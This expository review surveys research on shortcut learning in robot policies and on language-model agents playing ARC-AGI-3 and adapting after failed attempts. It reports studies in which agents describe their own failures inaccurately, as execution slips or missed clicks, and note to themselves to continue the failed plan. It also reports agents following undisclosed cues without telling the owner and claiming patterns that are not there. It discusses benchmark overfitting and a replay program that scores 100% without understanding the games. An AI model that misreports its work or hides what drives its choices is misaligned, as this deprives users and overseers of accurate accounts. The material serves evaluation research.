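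In another of their tests, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two only during testing. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of trials with familiar object-region combinations and in none with new ones, although it had seen every object and every region. The training data varied, but the policy learned to associate each object with particular regions.

New data may also be less necessary than ECT and RageVLA suggest. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 can often locate a moved object but reaches for its old place anyway. The instruction influences the arm both through the image, where the object's name helps pick out the matching part, and directly, through the part of the model that generates movements. With both routes open, the arm first closed on the right object in 29 of 200 rollouts with moved targets. That rose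 to 64 when the direct route was blocked and fell to zero when the image route was blocked.

The researchers then strengthened one route and removed the other's influence while the robot was running. If v is the network's normal output as it generates a movement, v_g is the change in v that the image route causes, and v_d is the change that the direct route causes, they used

v + 5v_g − v_d

instead of v. Success on the Object suite with swapped positions rose from 17% to 41%, without any training. Chen and colleagues also reached 41% there when they trained the whole of π0.5 with ECT. The correction cost only 1.5 points on standard LIBERO. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, because π0.5 didn't reliably match that name to the right bottle. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting positions that were also in the test, so the gain may be slightly too large.

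Varied data may therefore work partly by changing which of two existing signals controls the arm. *When Listening Becomes Easier* also suggests this. It made misleading visual cues unreliable during training, and the policies then relied more on language, although their internal states still contained the cue. Policies built on different vision-language models also followed a shortcut to different degrees after training on the same demonstrations, so the data are not the only cause.

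A different network design can help without new data. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a policy that receives the target's location and the required skill as separate inputs. After learning to rotate a carrot and move a banana, a real robot using this policy could also rotate the banana, which π0.5 failed to do.

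### Practising on the changed task

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a robot's program instead of training a policy. The model combines ready-made functions for finding objects, planning paths and moving the gripper. After each run, it can inspect what every function received and returned, along with pictures from before and after each step. It looks for the step that failed, repairs the program and runs it again.

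In one household task, a robot saw a radio on a table but never got close enough to pick it up. According to the records, its target position lay inside the safety margin around the table. The model rewrote the program to try approaching from other sides and stored that advice for later tasks.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, these detailed records raised average success on three LIBERO-PRO suites from 14% to 62%, and trying several alternative programs raised it to 72%. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE reached 99% across all 80 position and task changes.

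However, ASPIRE had practised on those changes. For each changed task, the model debugged its program on 15 layouts, and Lu and colleagues tested the finished program on 50 others. If two objects had swapped places, the model could adjust its program to the swap before the test, whereas π0.5 first encountered the swap during the test. The 99% shows that ASPIRE can solve a changed task after practising on it, and that its solution still works after small shifts. It doesn't measure success on changes ASPIRE hasn't practised.

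A separate test comes closer to that. The model, Opus 4.6, had notes from 90 other LIBERO tasks and wrote one program for each changed task in the Long suite, with no chance to debug it. Its programs succeeded in 31% of rollouts, compared with 4% for an earlier programming system. Newer models would probably do better.

The practice runs contain good evidence of adaptation. In one task, the robot has to push a plate to the front of a stove, but after the change a bowl and a box are in the way. Opus 4.6's program kept trying to push the plate and never succeeded. Opus 5.5's program cleared the obstacles first and succeeded in 84% of test rollouts. The program from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lifted the plate over them and succeeded in 62%. Neither successful program copied the human demonstration, in which the plate slides straight across an open table.

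In RAX, a similar system, a language model also develops its programs by trial and error. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept this trial and error separate from the test, which used unseen scenes. When a RAX program can't find an object or plan a movement, it can stop and return control to the language model. A policy like π0.5 has no such step, and its arm may continue to the usual place.

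### Does variety only widen the benchmark?

One could object that training on rearranged scenes just makes the benchmark bigger. ECT and RageVLA trained their policies on moved objects, and their developers knew that LIBERO-PRO moves objects. Neither used the test layouts, but they still don't meet Chollet's stricter standard, which requires the kind of change to be new to the developers.

The objection is only partly right about the positions of objects. Five different objects can be arranged on a table with 100 places in about 9 billion ways, and RageVLA had roughly 1,000 trajectories per task, so it can't have stored every arrangement. It could store one reach for each place, like the robot with a table of reaches described earlier. But even if the movement came from memory, it would first have to find the named object among the five to choose the right reach, which is most of what the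 original shortcut avoided.

The objection is stronger for anything the new data left constant. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added demonstrations of new instructions in familiar scenes. Success rose from 0% to 90% when π0.5 trained on a single new task, but only to 28% when it trained on many. A policy that had learned to follow instructions in general should not have done so much worse with more tasks, although the larger set may also have needed more training.

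If a test shows that the training data lacks some variation, developers can add it, and the next policy will probably pass that test. A stricter test changes something they didn't vary in the training data. When tested with new object names, the ECT policy still picked up the bowl. With repainted objects, RageVLA did worse than a policy trained without rearranged scenes.

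## Can a test made of unfamiliar games rule shortcuts out?

Testers who change one feature of a familiar task have to guess which feature an agent relies on. They can avoid this guess by setting a task unlike any the agent has seen, so that stored answers are useless. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, is the fullest attempt at such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, launched it in March 2026. The test is based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently an agent learns new skills.

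### How the earlier puzzles wore out

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) are sets of static puzzles made of coloured grids, like those in ConceptARC. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep private, so memorised answers don't help. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. In 2025, the best competition score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

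*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can raise such scores without seeing a single private puzzle:

1. Have a model invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers with a program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.
4. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

If the private puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, most of them will closely resemble something in the training data, so the model has little left to work out, like the robot that stores a reaching movement for every square centimetre of the table.

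The foundation believes this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those numbers.

The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have been public since 2019. It could have learned the colour code from a few web pages. The slip shows that the model recognised the kind of test, but it does not show that the model had trained on millions of imitations or that its answers depended on them.

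*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) has better evidence of what specialised training can do. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. The network is tiny by current standards, so its score probably came from practice on this kind of puzzle rather than from general knowledge. The winning entry that year solved 91.25% of the private puzzles.

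### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn, the agent presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win.

The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine it with others. In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol until it matches another one and brings it to the goal. The designers made the games require only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide, or that one shape can be inside another. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

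Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 *semi-private* games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have few mechanisms in common with them. The designers intended this difference so that training a model on imitations of the public games would cover little of the test.

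The foundation also checks that its games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose each game takes 400 lines to solve, and the two solutions share 320 of those lines. A joint program needs the 320 shared lines and 80 more for each game, or 480 in all. That is 40% shorter than 800 lines, so the pair passes.

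The check is in fact very lenient. Let A and B be the lengths of the shortest programs that solve each game, and J the length of the shortest one that solves both. The pair fails if

J ≤ (A + B) / 2

The joint program can solve either game alone, so J can't be smaller than A or B. The pair can therefore fail only if A, B and J are all equal, meaning the second game adds nothing to the first. People write longer programs than necessary, so in practice the check may catch somewhat more. It excludes the same game in different colours, but not a family of games with much in common.

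### Keeping luck out

An agent could also win an unfamiliar game by trying everything. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a trial competition with three public and three hidden games. Some of the games were too easy to win by random search. The winning agent learned to predict which actions would change the screen and focused on those. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, but needed about 256,000 actions.

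The designers therefore tested the later games with random play. Random play should not solve any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the first within a million steps. They also limited a random player's chance of solving a level to 1 in 10,000. They tolerate some luck on first levels because these are meant to be easy. Random play wins the first level of ls20 1 time in 355.

The scoring rule discourages brute force as well, because it counts every action, including those the agent spends on finding out how the game works. PHYRE's AUCCESS also rewarded early success, but it counted whole attempts, not the moves within one. If people need h actions to complete level *l* and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

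S_l = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes 1,000 actions where people take 20 scores 0.04%. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score as 115%, as does the version of the formula above, which comes from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026). But the formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 132%, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level *l* has weight *l*, and the game's score is

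E = min(Σ *l*, Σ *l* S_l) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where both sums run over the levels that the agent completed. The final score is the average of E over all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels, so the weights add up to 15. An agent matches the human action count on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. It earns 1 for the first level, 2 × ¼ = 0.5 for the second and 3 × ¼ = 0.75 for the third. Its score is

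(1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 15 = 15%

Had it matched people on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%.

A score of 100% is well above the average person's. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. For each level, h is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, so those who gave up don't affect h. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

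Official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. The paper describes the effect as negligible, since such a slow solution would score at most 4% for the level. But the agent also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight. The rule could lower the agent's score by more than the paper suggests if the agent is slow to understand a game and then plays it well.

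### Practising for the games, or for the format

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. One, *task-specific overfitting*, is preparing an agent with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on them. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, with no more understanding than the robot with one stored reach. The official leaderboard therefore excludes scores on the public games.

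*Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing an agent for this type of game, for example by training it on thousands of imitations or giving it advice on how to play. Keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent this, because the preparation can also help with unseen games. ARC Prize is right that hidden games "can't be memorized", but an agent can still memorize their format.

Much of the advice could be in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. The foundation therefore decided to test all models with the same short prompt and no added tools. It supports this decision with an experiment on a harness that researchers at Duke University built while they had access to only three public games. The harness let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. The foundation tried it on the other public games.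 In a variant of one game, TR87, the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls this clear evidence that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% was also a success on an unseen game. The harness helped greatly in one new game and not at all in another. The results also show that the model could read the screen and use the controls well enough to win, which makes a score of 0% harder to interpret.

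### Winning a level for the wrong reason

An agent can also find a shortcut by accident in a game it has never seen. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs and found a clear case in a game called ka59. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions after wrongly concluding that clicking teleports the character, a belief that happened to work there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

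This is a small example of a shortcut. Later levels require new actions, which revealed the shortcut without any tester having to guess the cue. The weights also limit how much the lucky win added to the model's score, which was 2.04% for the whole game.

Familiarity with other games could also hurt performance. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for *Tetris*, *Pong* or another well-known game that looked similar, then wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as *Breakout*, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball. Coding agents first reviewed these records, and a person checked their findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the official runs, so its explanations come from a separate run with a different setup.

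### From below 1% to 99.9%

No model scored above 1% when the benchmark launched. *Continual Harness* (Karten) reports that the best verified score was still 1.5% at the end of June. The table gives official scores from then on, with a harness shared by all models and, where available, with one that uses the memory features of the model's provider.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Common harness | Provider's harness |
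|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The second column of scores exists because of an argument OpenAI made in July. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn from its past moves and short notes about them. When this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest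 part.

The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. Any familiarity with the public games would have helped the model under both conditions, so they are adequate for this comparison, although they are a weak test of generalisation.

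The foundation then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways on its semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each amount of reasoning the model could do before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Common harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
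| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made little difference with the provider's harness, but with the common harness the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the common harness keeps. That explanation would fit OpenAI's diagnosis, although the foundation didn't test it.

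At the maximum setting and with its provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected action counts to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games, but once a model had worked out the mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as people.

The action count does not measure the cost of thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

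### Does a harness reveal ability or supply it?

OpenAI argues that its settings reveal an ability the model already had. The settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI's products use them for every kind of work. A person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't learn the rules.

ARC Prize accepts part of this and now publishes both scores. It still prefers to compare models with the common harness, because the conditions are then the same for all of them. That harness lets a model keep any notes it writes, and the foundation believes a truly general intelligence should be able to win that way. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that this isn't an unreasonable demand. Faisal reports that this was the best score with the common harness, although GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its own harness.

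The score with the provider's harness is better evidence of whether the model adapts to a new game, because keeping a model's earlier reasoning can't provide a rule that the model never found. The other score also reflects a real skill, deciding what to write down, and GPT-6 Astra was worse at that than at working out the games.

The argument is harder to apply to a harness that also directs the model's work. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) have the model write a program that simulates the game. Their harness checks the program's predictions against every move so far and has the model repair the program when a prediction is wrong. It also tracks which actions have uncertain effects and directs exploration towards them. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3%.

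The researchers compare these results with 1.5% and 0.5% for the models alone. Those figures appear to be the official scores on the harder semi-private games, which would exaggerate the improvement. The improvement would still be very large without that mismatch, since GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores on the two sets differed by less than a factor of two. When Courtis and colleagues removed the part that tracks uncertainty, the score fell by 20 points. Evidently that part helped decide what to try next, which the model didn't do unprompted.

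In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and credited the system's design as well as the model. Banwait lists the 100% as a public-game score that nobody has independently certified. The replay program shows that a perfect score on the public games can mean very little, though AVO may have worked differently.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) examined how much of this help a strong model needs by comparing four versions of one harness on the public games. In the plainest version, the agent kept a written description of the game. The second version also required it to maintain a simulation, the third added a requirement to simplify the simulation, and the fourth added a requirement to check it against everything that had happened. The agent could run code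 in all four versions.

With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the most demanding version scored highest, but switching to the better model often changed the score more than switching versions did. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, completed every public level with the plainest version and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The extra procedures had made up for weaknesses that the newer model mostly didn't have. Rodionov cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its success shows only that agents can now complete those games.

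Some harnesses supply knowledge that the game was supposed to test. Banwait's harness begins by describing the screen to the model. Some of the description is exact, such as how many steps away an object is or whether two shapes match after a rotation. The rest is guesswork based on how designers usually build games, such as that a long bar at the edge of the screen probably shows the moves left, or that a hollow box is probably the goal. Each guess comes with a test that takes one move.

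Banwait argues that models fail mainly because they receive the screen as a grid of numbers. On the first level of ls20, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it had only the numbers. It finished in at most 24 with a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description and could run code. This was a single trial on an easy level. Number grids are also no longer an obstacle for the strongest models, since GPT-5.6 Sol received the games as text in OpenAI's tests and still tripled its score when it could remember its reasoning.

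Banwait's agent scored 59.4% in a single pass on the public games but 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The hidden games are harder, and the nine-hour limit probably had to cover more of them, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone. But the guesses about objects may also have been less useful on the hidden games. On 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop the descriptions, the guesses were right between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess, while the exact measurements stayed correct.

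*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for an agent built on the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests its ideas with short runs of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs into files. It doesn't train on the test games, but one of the selected entries used a version of the model trained on recordings of such agents at work. The gap between 16.53 and 75.56 is a reason not to treat a competition score as a property of the underlying model alone, since the score also reflects the work of the people who prepared the agent.

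The foundation objects to a harness that improves performance on ARC-AGI-3 "without improving performance on any other domain", which is a sensible way to tell the two kinds of help apart. Keeping the model's reasoning passes that test because it also helps with software and other long tasks, while a guess that hollow boxes are goals fails it. A searchable record of past moves, like the one in the Duke harness, is closer to a general memory than to advice about games. The foundation seems to have come to value such tools. According to Faisal, in December it awarded first place in its paper competition to Alexis Fox, who had helped build the Duke harness, and co-authors. They won for giving a model a complete record that it can search with code.

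### Adaptation, or familiarity with the format?

GPT-6 Astra can't have replayed stored solutions to the semi-private games unless they leaked, and random search can't explain how few actions it used. Its notes also suggest that it worked out each game as it went. They recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a shorthand that the model made up for the game. In a maze called tu93, where it could also write code, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for fighting guards and then modelled the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. A model with only a general habit of pressing keys and watching the screen could not have written rules this specific.

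But the model may also have practised extensively on similar games before the test. The foundation showed the first games in July 2025 and published 25 in March 2026, so any developer could have generated thousands of imitations by September. The foundation's explanation of how ARC-AGI-2 stopped being a useful test would then apply here too. The published records don't show whether this happened, because a model trained on imitation games would also keep good notes and waste few moves. The rise from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September doesn't show it either. GPT-6 Astra was a stronger model in general, and the increase would look much the same if some of it came from specialised training.

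The private games differ more from the public ones than the private tasks did in ARC-AGI-2, which should make imitations of the public games less useful. It is hard to say how much less, since all 135 games share the same grid, controls and progression from an easy first level. The check on pairs of games also allows them to have a good deal in common. An agent could know from the start to press each key once, look for the object that moves and expect the second level to build on the first.

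Such knowledge isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who has played many puzzle games will do better at a new one, and people usually count that as experience. The human testers gained some experience too, because they completed about nine games in a 90-minute session. By the last one they knew the format, even though each game was new. The agent's familiarity becomes a shortcut only if its methods fail when the format changes in ways that a good explorer would handle.

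GPT-6 Astra also did well on the hardest Interphyre puzzles and on the standard LIBERO tasks, which makes it unlikely that it had learned only to play games on a 64 by 64 grid. These results don't show how well it would handle a completely new kind of test, because neither benchmark is secret and the model had different support in each.

A more direct test would keep the rules of the private games and change their presentation. The testers could use hexagonal cells or have each key act on a different object. They could let people try the new versions first to make sure they were no harder. A model that had learned to explore should need few extra actions, while the action counts of one that relied on conventions common to ARC-AGI-3 games should rise much more than people's do. The testers could also change a rule halfway through a game, so that a method that had just worked stopped working.

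Even a perfect score would leave much untested. ARC Prize points out that the games are predictable, with fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not regard GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. In these games, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true in a kitchen or an office.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The first models to attempt it will face a format that their developers haven't been able to practise for. Familiarity will therefore be a less likely explanation for scores from the first weeks than for scores achieved after developers can study the public examples.

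## Do language-model agents change course when a familiar approach fails?

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can find a working method in a game it has never seen. But the rules of those games stay fixed, so the score is weaker evidence of what an agent does when a method it relies on stops working. Three studies from late 2026 tested this with robot tasks in which the obvious movement fails for a hidden reason, puzzles that a promising move can ruin, and household errands in which a usually helpful cue is sometimes misleading.

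### Repeating the choice that failed

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, built around hidden traps. In one task, a key turns in only one direction. In another, a card lies too flat for the gripper to pinch. The instructions never mention the trap. The researchers tested every version of every task with two scripted programs. The program that accounted for the trap succeeded and the one that didn't failed, so the tasks are possible but the obvious approach doesn't work.

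Six models controlled the arm, and each could move the gripper, look through two cameras and run its own code. Each model faced three versions of every task, 120 in all, with up to three attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent learned only that it had failed. In 34 of the tasks, the scene then reset with the same trap in place, and the agent kept the full record of its actions.

GPT-6 Astra solved 50% of the tasks on the first attempt and 87% within three. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 48% and 83%, and the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 8% and 20%. The leading agents usually found another way when a grasp was blocked. They had more trouble with misleading shapes and hidden weights, so the researchers looked more closely at runs by GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four tasks of that kind.

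| Task | Hidden cause | What the agents did | Success when told the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cubes in a box | A nearly invisible lid covers the box | Removed the lid in 0 of 36 attempts | 3 of 4 |
| Take a card off a shelf | One end is weighted, so the card tips if that end comes out first | After failing this way, Astra and Opus did it again in 10 of 11 retries | 9 of 9 |
| Stack four boxes | One is an empty carton that collapses under a load | After a collapse, the next stack collapsed in 15 of 17 retries | 4 of 4 |
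| Put a phone in a box that fits | Clear end caps make the phone longer than it looks | Chose the right box in 8 of 35 attempts | 6 of 6 |

The card task gives the clearest evidence of repetition. An agent picking an end at random would have only about a 0.6% chance of choosing the heavy end in at least 10 of 11 retries. The stacking result is weaker evidence because a random order would also leave the carton under another box three times out of four. It shows that the agents didn't learn which box was weak, but they may have tried different orders. In the lid task, no agent touched the lid in any of the 24 retries (36 attempts minus 12 first attempts).

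### Could the arm simply be clumsy?

An agent might know what to do and still fail because it can't control the gripper well enough. To test this, Xie and colleagues gave the same tasks to fresh agents with the same arm, cameras and controls, and told them the hidden cause of the earlier failures but not how to deal with it. Knowing the cause wouldn't improve their control of the gripper, so if imprecise movement had caused the failures, the informed agents should have failed too. Instead, they succeeded in 22 of 23 runs, which shows that the earlier agents had enough skill to do the tasks but hadn't identified the cause.

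A larger experiment on eight tasks made a stricter comparison by varying only the information agents received. Each fresh agent saw the record of a failed first attempt and had one retry. When agents knew only that the attempt had failed, Opus succeeded in 43% of runs and Astra in 29%. Giving them a measurement of how far the result had missed the goal raised these rates to 53% and 50%, and telling them the hidden cause raised them to 93% and 71%.

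This rules out clumsiness as the main explanation for Opus and Astra, the only models included in the table's 75–100% success rates. Clumsiness could still be the main explanation for weaker models. Sonnet succeeded in only 61% of runs when it knew the cause, and it kept hold of the object on its first grasp less than half as often as Opus.

A strong agent can miss the cause of a failure. In one retry with the invisible lid, Opus tried to lower a cube to a height of 4.5 cm, but the gripper stopped at 6.1 cm. Opus decided that it had grazed the wall of the box, moved the cube inward and stalled at the same height. It then concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box. A fresh Opus agent that knew about the lid lowered the empty gripper to check, met the same obstruction, swept the lid away and finished the task. In 51% of the attempts where Opus and Astra missed the cause, they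 blamed a slip and adjusted the speed, force or distance.

The agents did better across the whole benchmark than on these four tasks, which are among the hardest for them. On the tasks that reset, Opus solved 79% within three attempts when it kept its history, but 58% when a fresh agent with no memory made each retry. Astra solved 86% and 62%, respectively. For example, after failing to pinch the flat card, Astra slid it to the edge of the board and grasped the part that stuck out.

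### Rebuilding the same dead end

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu et al., September 2026) tested agents on 114 puzzle levels in six games, which they played by clicking and dragging, as a person would. The levels are grouped into 16 objectives, most of which require an agent to finish several levels within an hour. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 objectives, scoring 91.7% because each game has equal weight. One human player completed all 16.

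Astra failed only the hard tier of *Bolt Unscrew*, a game in which the player frees boards by moving their screws into a few empty holes. Freeing a board can open up more holes, but moving a screw without freeing a board uses one up. When no empty hole is left, the level is lost. The game doesn't announce this, and further moves have no effect.

The retry experiment used weaker models than Astra. It mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller repeat also included GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers restarted *Bolt Unscrew* levels that agents had lost and let an agent try again. In each retry, the agent had either no memory of the lost attempt, its full history, or a written summary of what had gone wrong. It reached exactly the same dead end in 79% of retries and never finished a level in the 126 retries.

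On one game level, the agent freed four boards in its first three moves, as many as a verified solution does. The solution's next move frees three more boards and makes a hole available again. The agent instead used up its last holes without freeing another board, and it lost the same way in 10 of 12 retries.

The repeated dead ends are stronger evidence than the lack of any finished level. Each retry allowed one attempt of at most five minutes. In a related experiment with the same time limit, no run by GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 24 actions, and the verified solution to that level takes 16 moves. So an agent with a good plan might have run out of time. The time limit can't explain the 79%, because those agents had already lost the level.

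Astra eventually changed its approach when it could also write code. On the fourth hard level, its first five attempts hit a dead end without freeing any boards, and it finished the level on the eighth. The human also hit such a dead end at first, then changed the opening moves and finished on the third attempt.

### What the agents wrote down

GPT-5.6 Sol's notes help explain why memory didn't prevent the same mistake. In all 24 summaries from the main experiment, it attributed the failure to faulty execution or missing information, such as a click that "did not register". None of the summaries included a different plan or the fact that the free holes had run out, and 15 included instructions to continue the failed plan. An agent that believes such a note has reason to click more carefully but not to move different screws. Some of the histories ended before the final picture of the lost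 board, so the agents had not always seen all the evidence.

More detailed memory can even encourage repetition, at least in small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The models were more likely to repeat a failed command after the harness recorded it word for word. Over a fixed set of four commands, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the text, regardless of the error message. Deleting the failed attempt didn't solve the problem, because it returned the model to the situation in which it had made the mistake. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect.

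A similar effect might have contributed to the *Bolt Unscrew* results. In the smaller repeat, agents returned to the same dead end in 12 of 18 retries without memory, 16 of 18 with their full history and 15 of 18 with a summary. These samples are too small to show that memory did harm, and in LEAF a full history clearly helped the stronger models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents could recognise a lost board. GPT-5.6 Sol took over 24 lost boards and, without a hint, got back to a playable one in 8 cases. When the researchers told it that the board could not be completed, it recovered in 23. But restarting rarely led to a better plan. Of 45 runs that recovered after being told, 34 reached a new dead end within the time limit.

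This is consistent with LEAF, where information usually led to success, because the robot agents learned why they had failed, while the puzzle agents learned only that they had. In another experiment, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a card explaining the games' rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. An agent can know that a screw needs a free hole and still not foresee that its next two moves will fill the last free holes.

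### Following a cue that is sometimes wrong

In *Beyond the Task* (November 2026), Rahman, Zhang and colleagues had agents control a simulated home robot. In each episode, the robot received 24 requests, such as fetching the owner's glasses, without being told which room to search. The researchers planted a regularity that revealed the right room, such as an arrow on the floor pointing to it or a repeating cycle of rooms, and did not tell the agents about it. Matching episodes had the same requests but no regularity, so the arrow, for example, pointed to a random room.

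The full study covers 360 episodes, in some of which the agents had extra instructions, helpers or more memory. In the standard version, each of four agents completed 15 episodes with the regularity and 15 without it.

| Agent | Gain in choosing the right room first | Episodes in which it mentioned the cue | Entered the wrong room when the cue pointed there | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
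| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 points | 7% | 59% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 points | 67% | 53% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 points | 33% | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 points | 13% | 32% | 22% |

All the agents except DeepSeek clearly used the cue, but only Gemini mentioned it in most episodes. No agent told the owner about the cue or remarked on its failures. When the researchers asked the agents to report any pattern they noticed, GPT-6.1 Sol told the owner about the cue in 47% of episodes and Gemini in 93%. The request also led to more false reports. In episodes without the regularities, Opus claimed to see one 79% of the time, up from 33%.

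It is less clear that the agents should have stopped following the cue. The cue was wrong on requests 14, 17, 20 and 23, but right on all the others. After the first failure, it was still right on seven of the ten remaining requests, so an agent that abandoned it then would have lost a useful cue. Some agents may also have followed the arrow because it was an arrow, without learning from earlier requests that it was useful. The study therefore gives good evidence that agents rely on cues they don't disclose, but weaker evidence that they fail to adapt.

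### Three different faults

In LEAF, the agent has a wrong belief about an object, such as which end of the card to slide out. It has the skill to do the task, so the right explanation usually fixes the problem. In *Bolt Unscrew*, the agent misjudges what it will have left after a sequence of moves. Restarting restores the free holes but doesn't improve its plan for using them. The household robot completes nearly all its errands and is usually right to follow the cue. Its main fault is that it doesn't warn its owner when a changed arrow might mislead it, and the owner has no other way of knowing.

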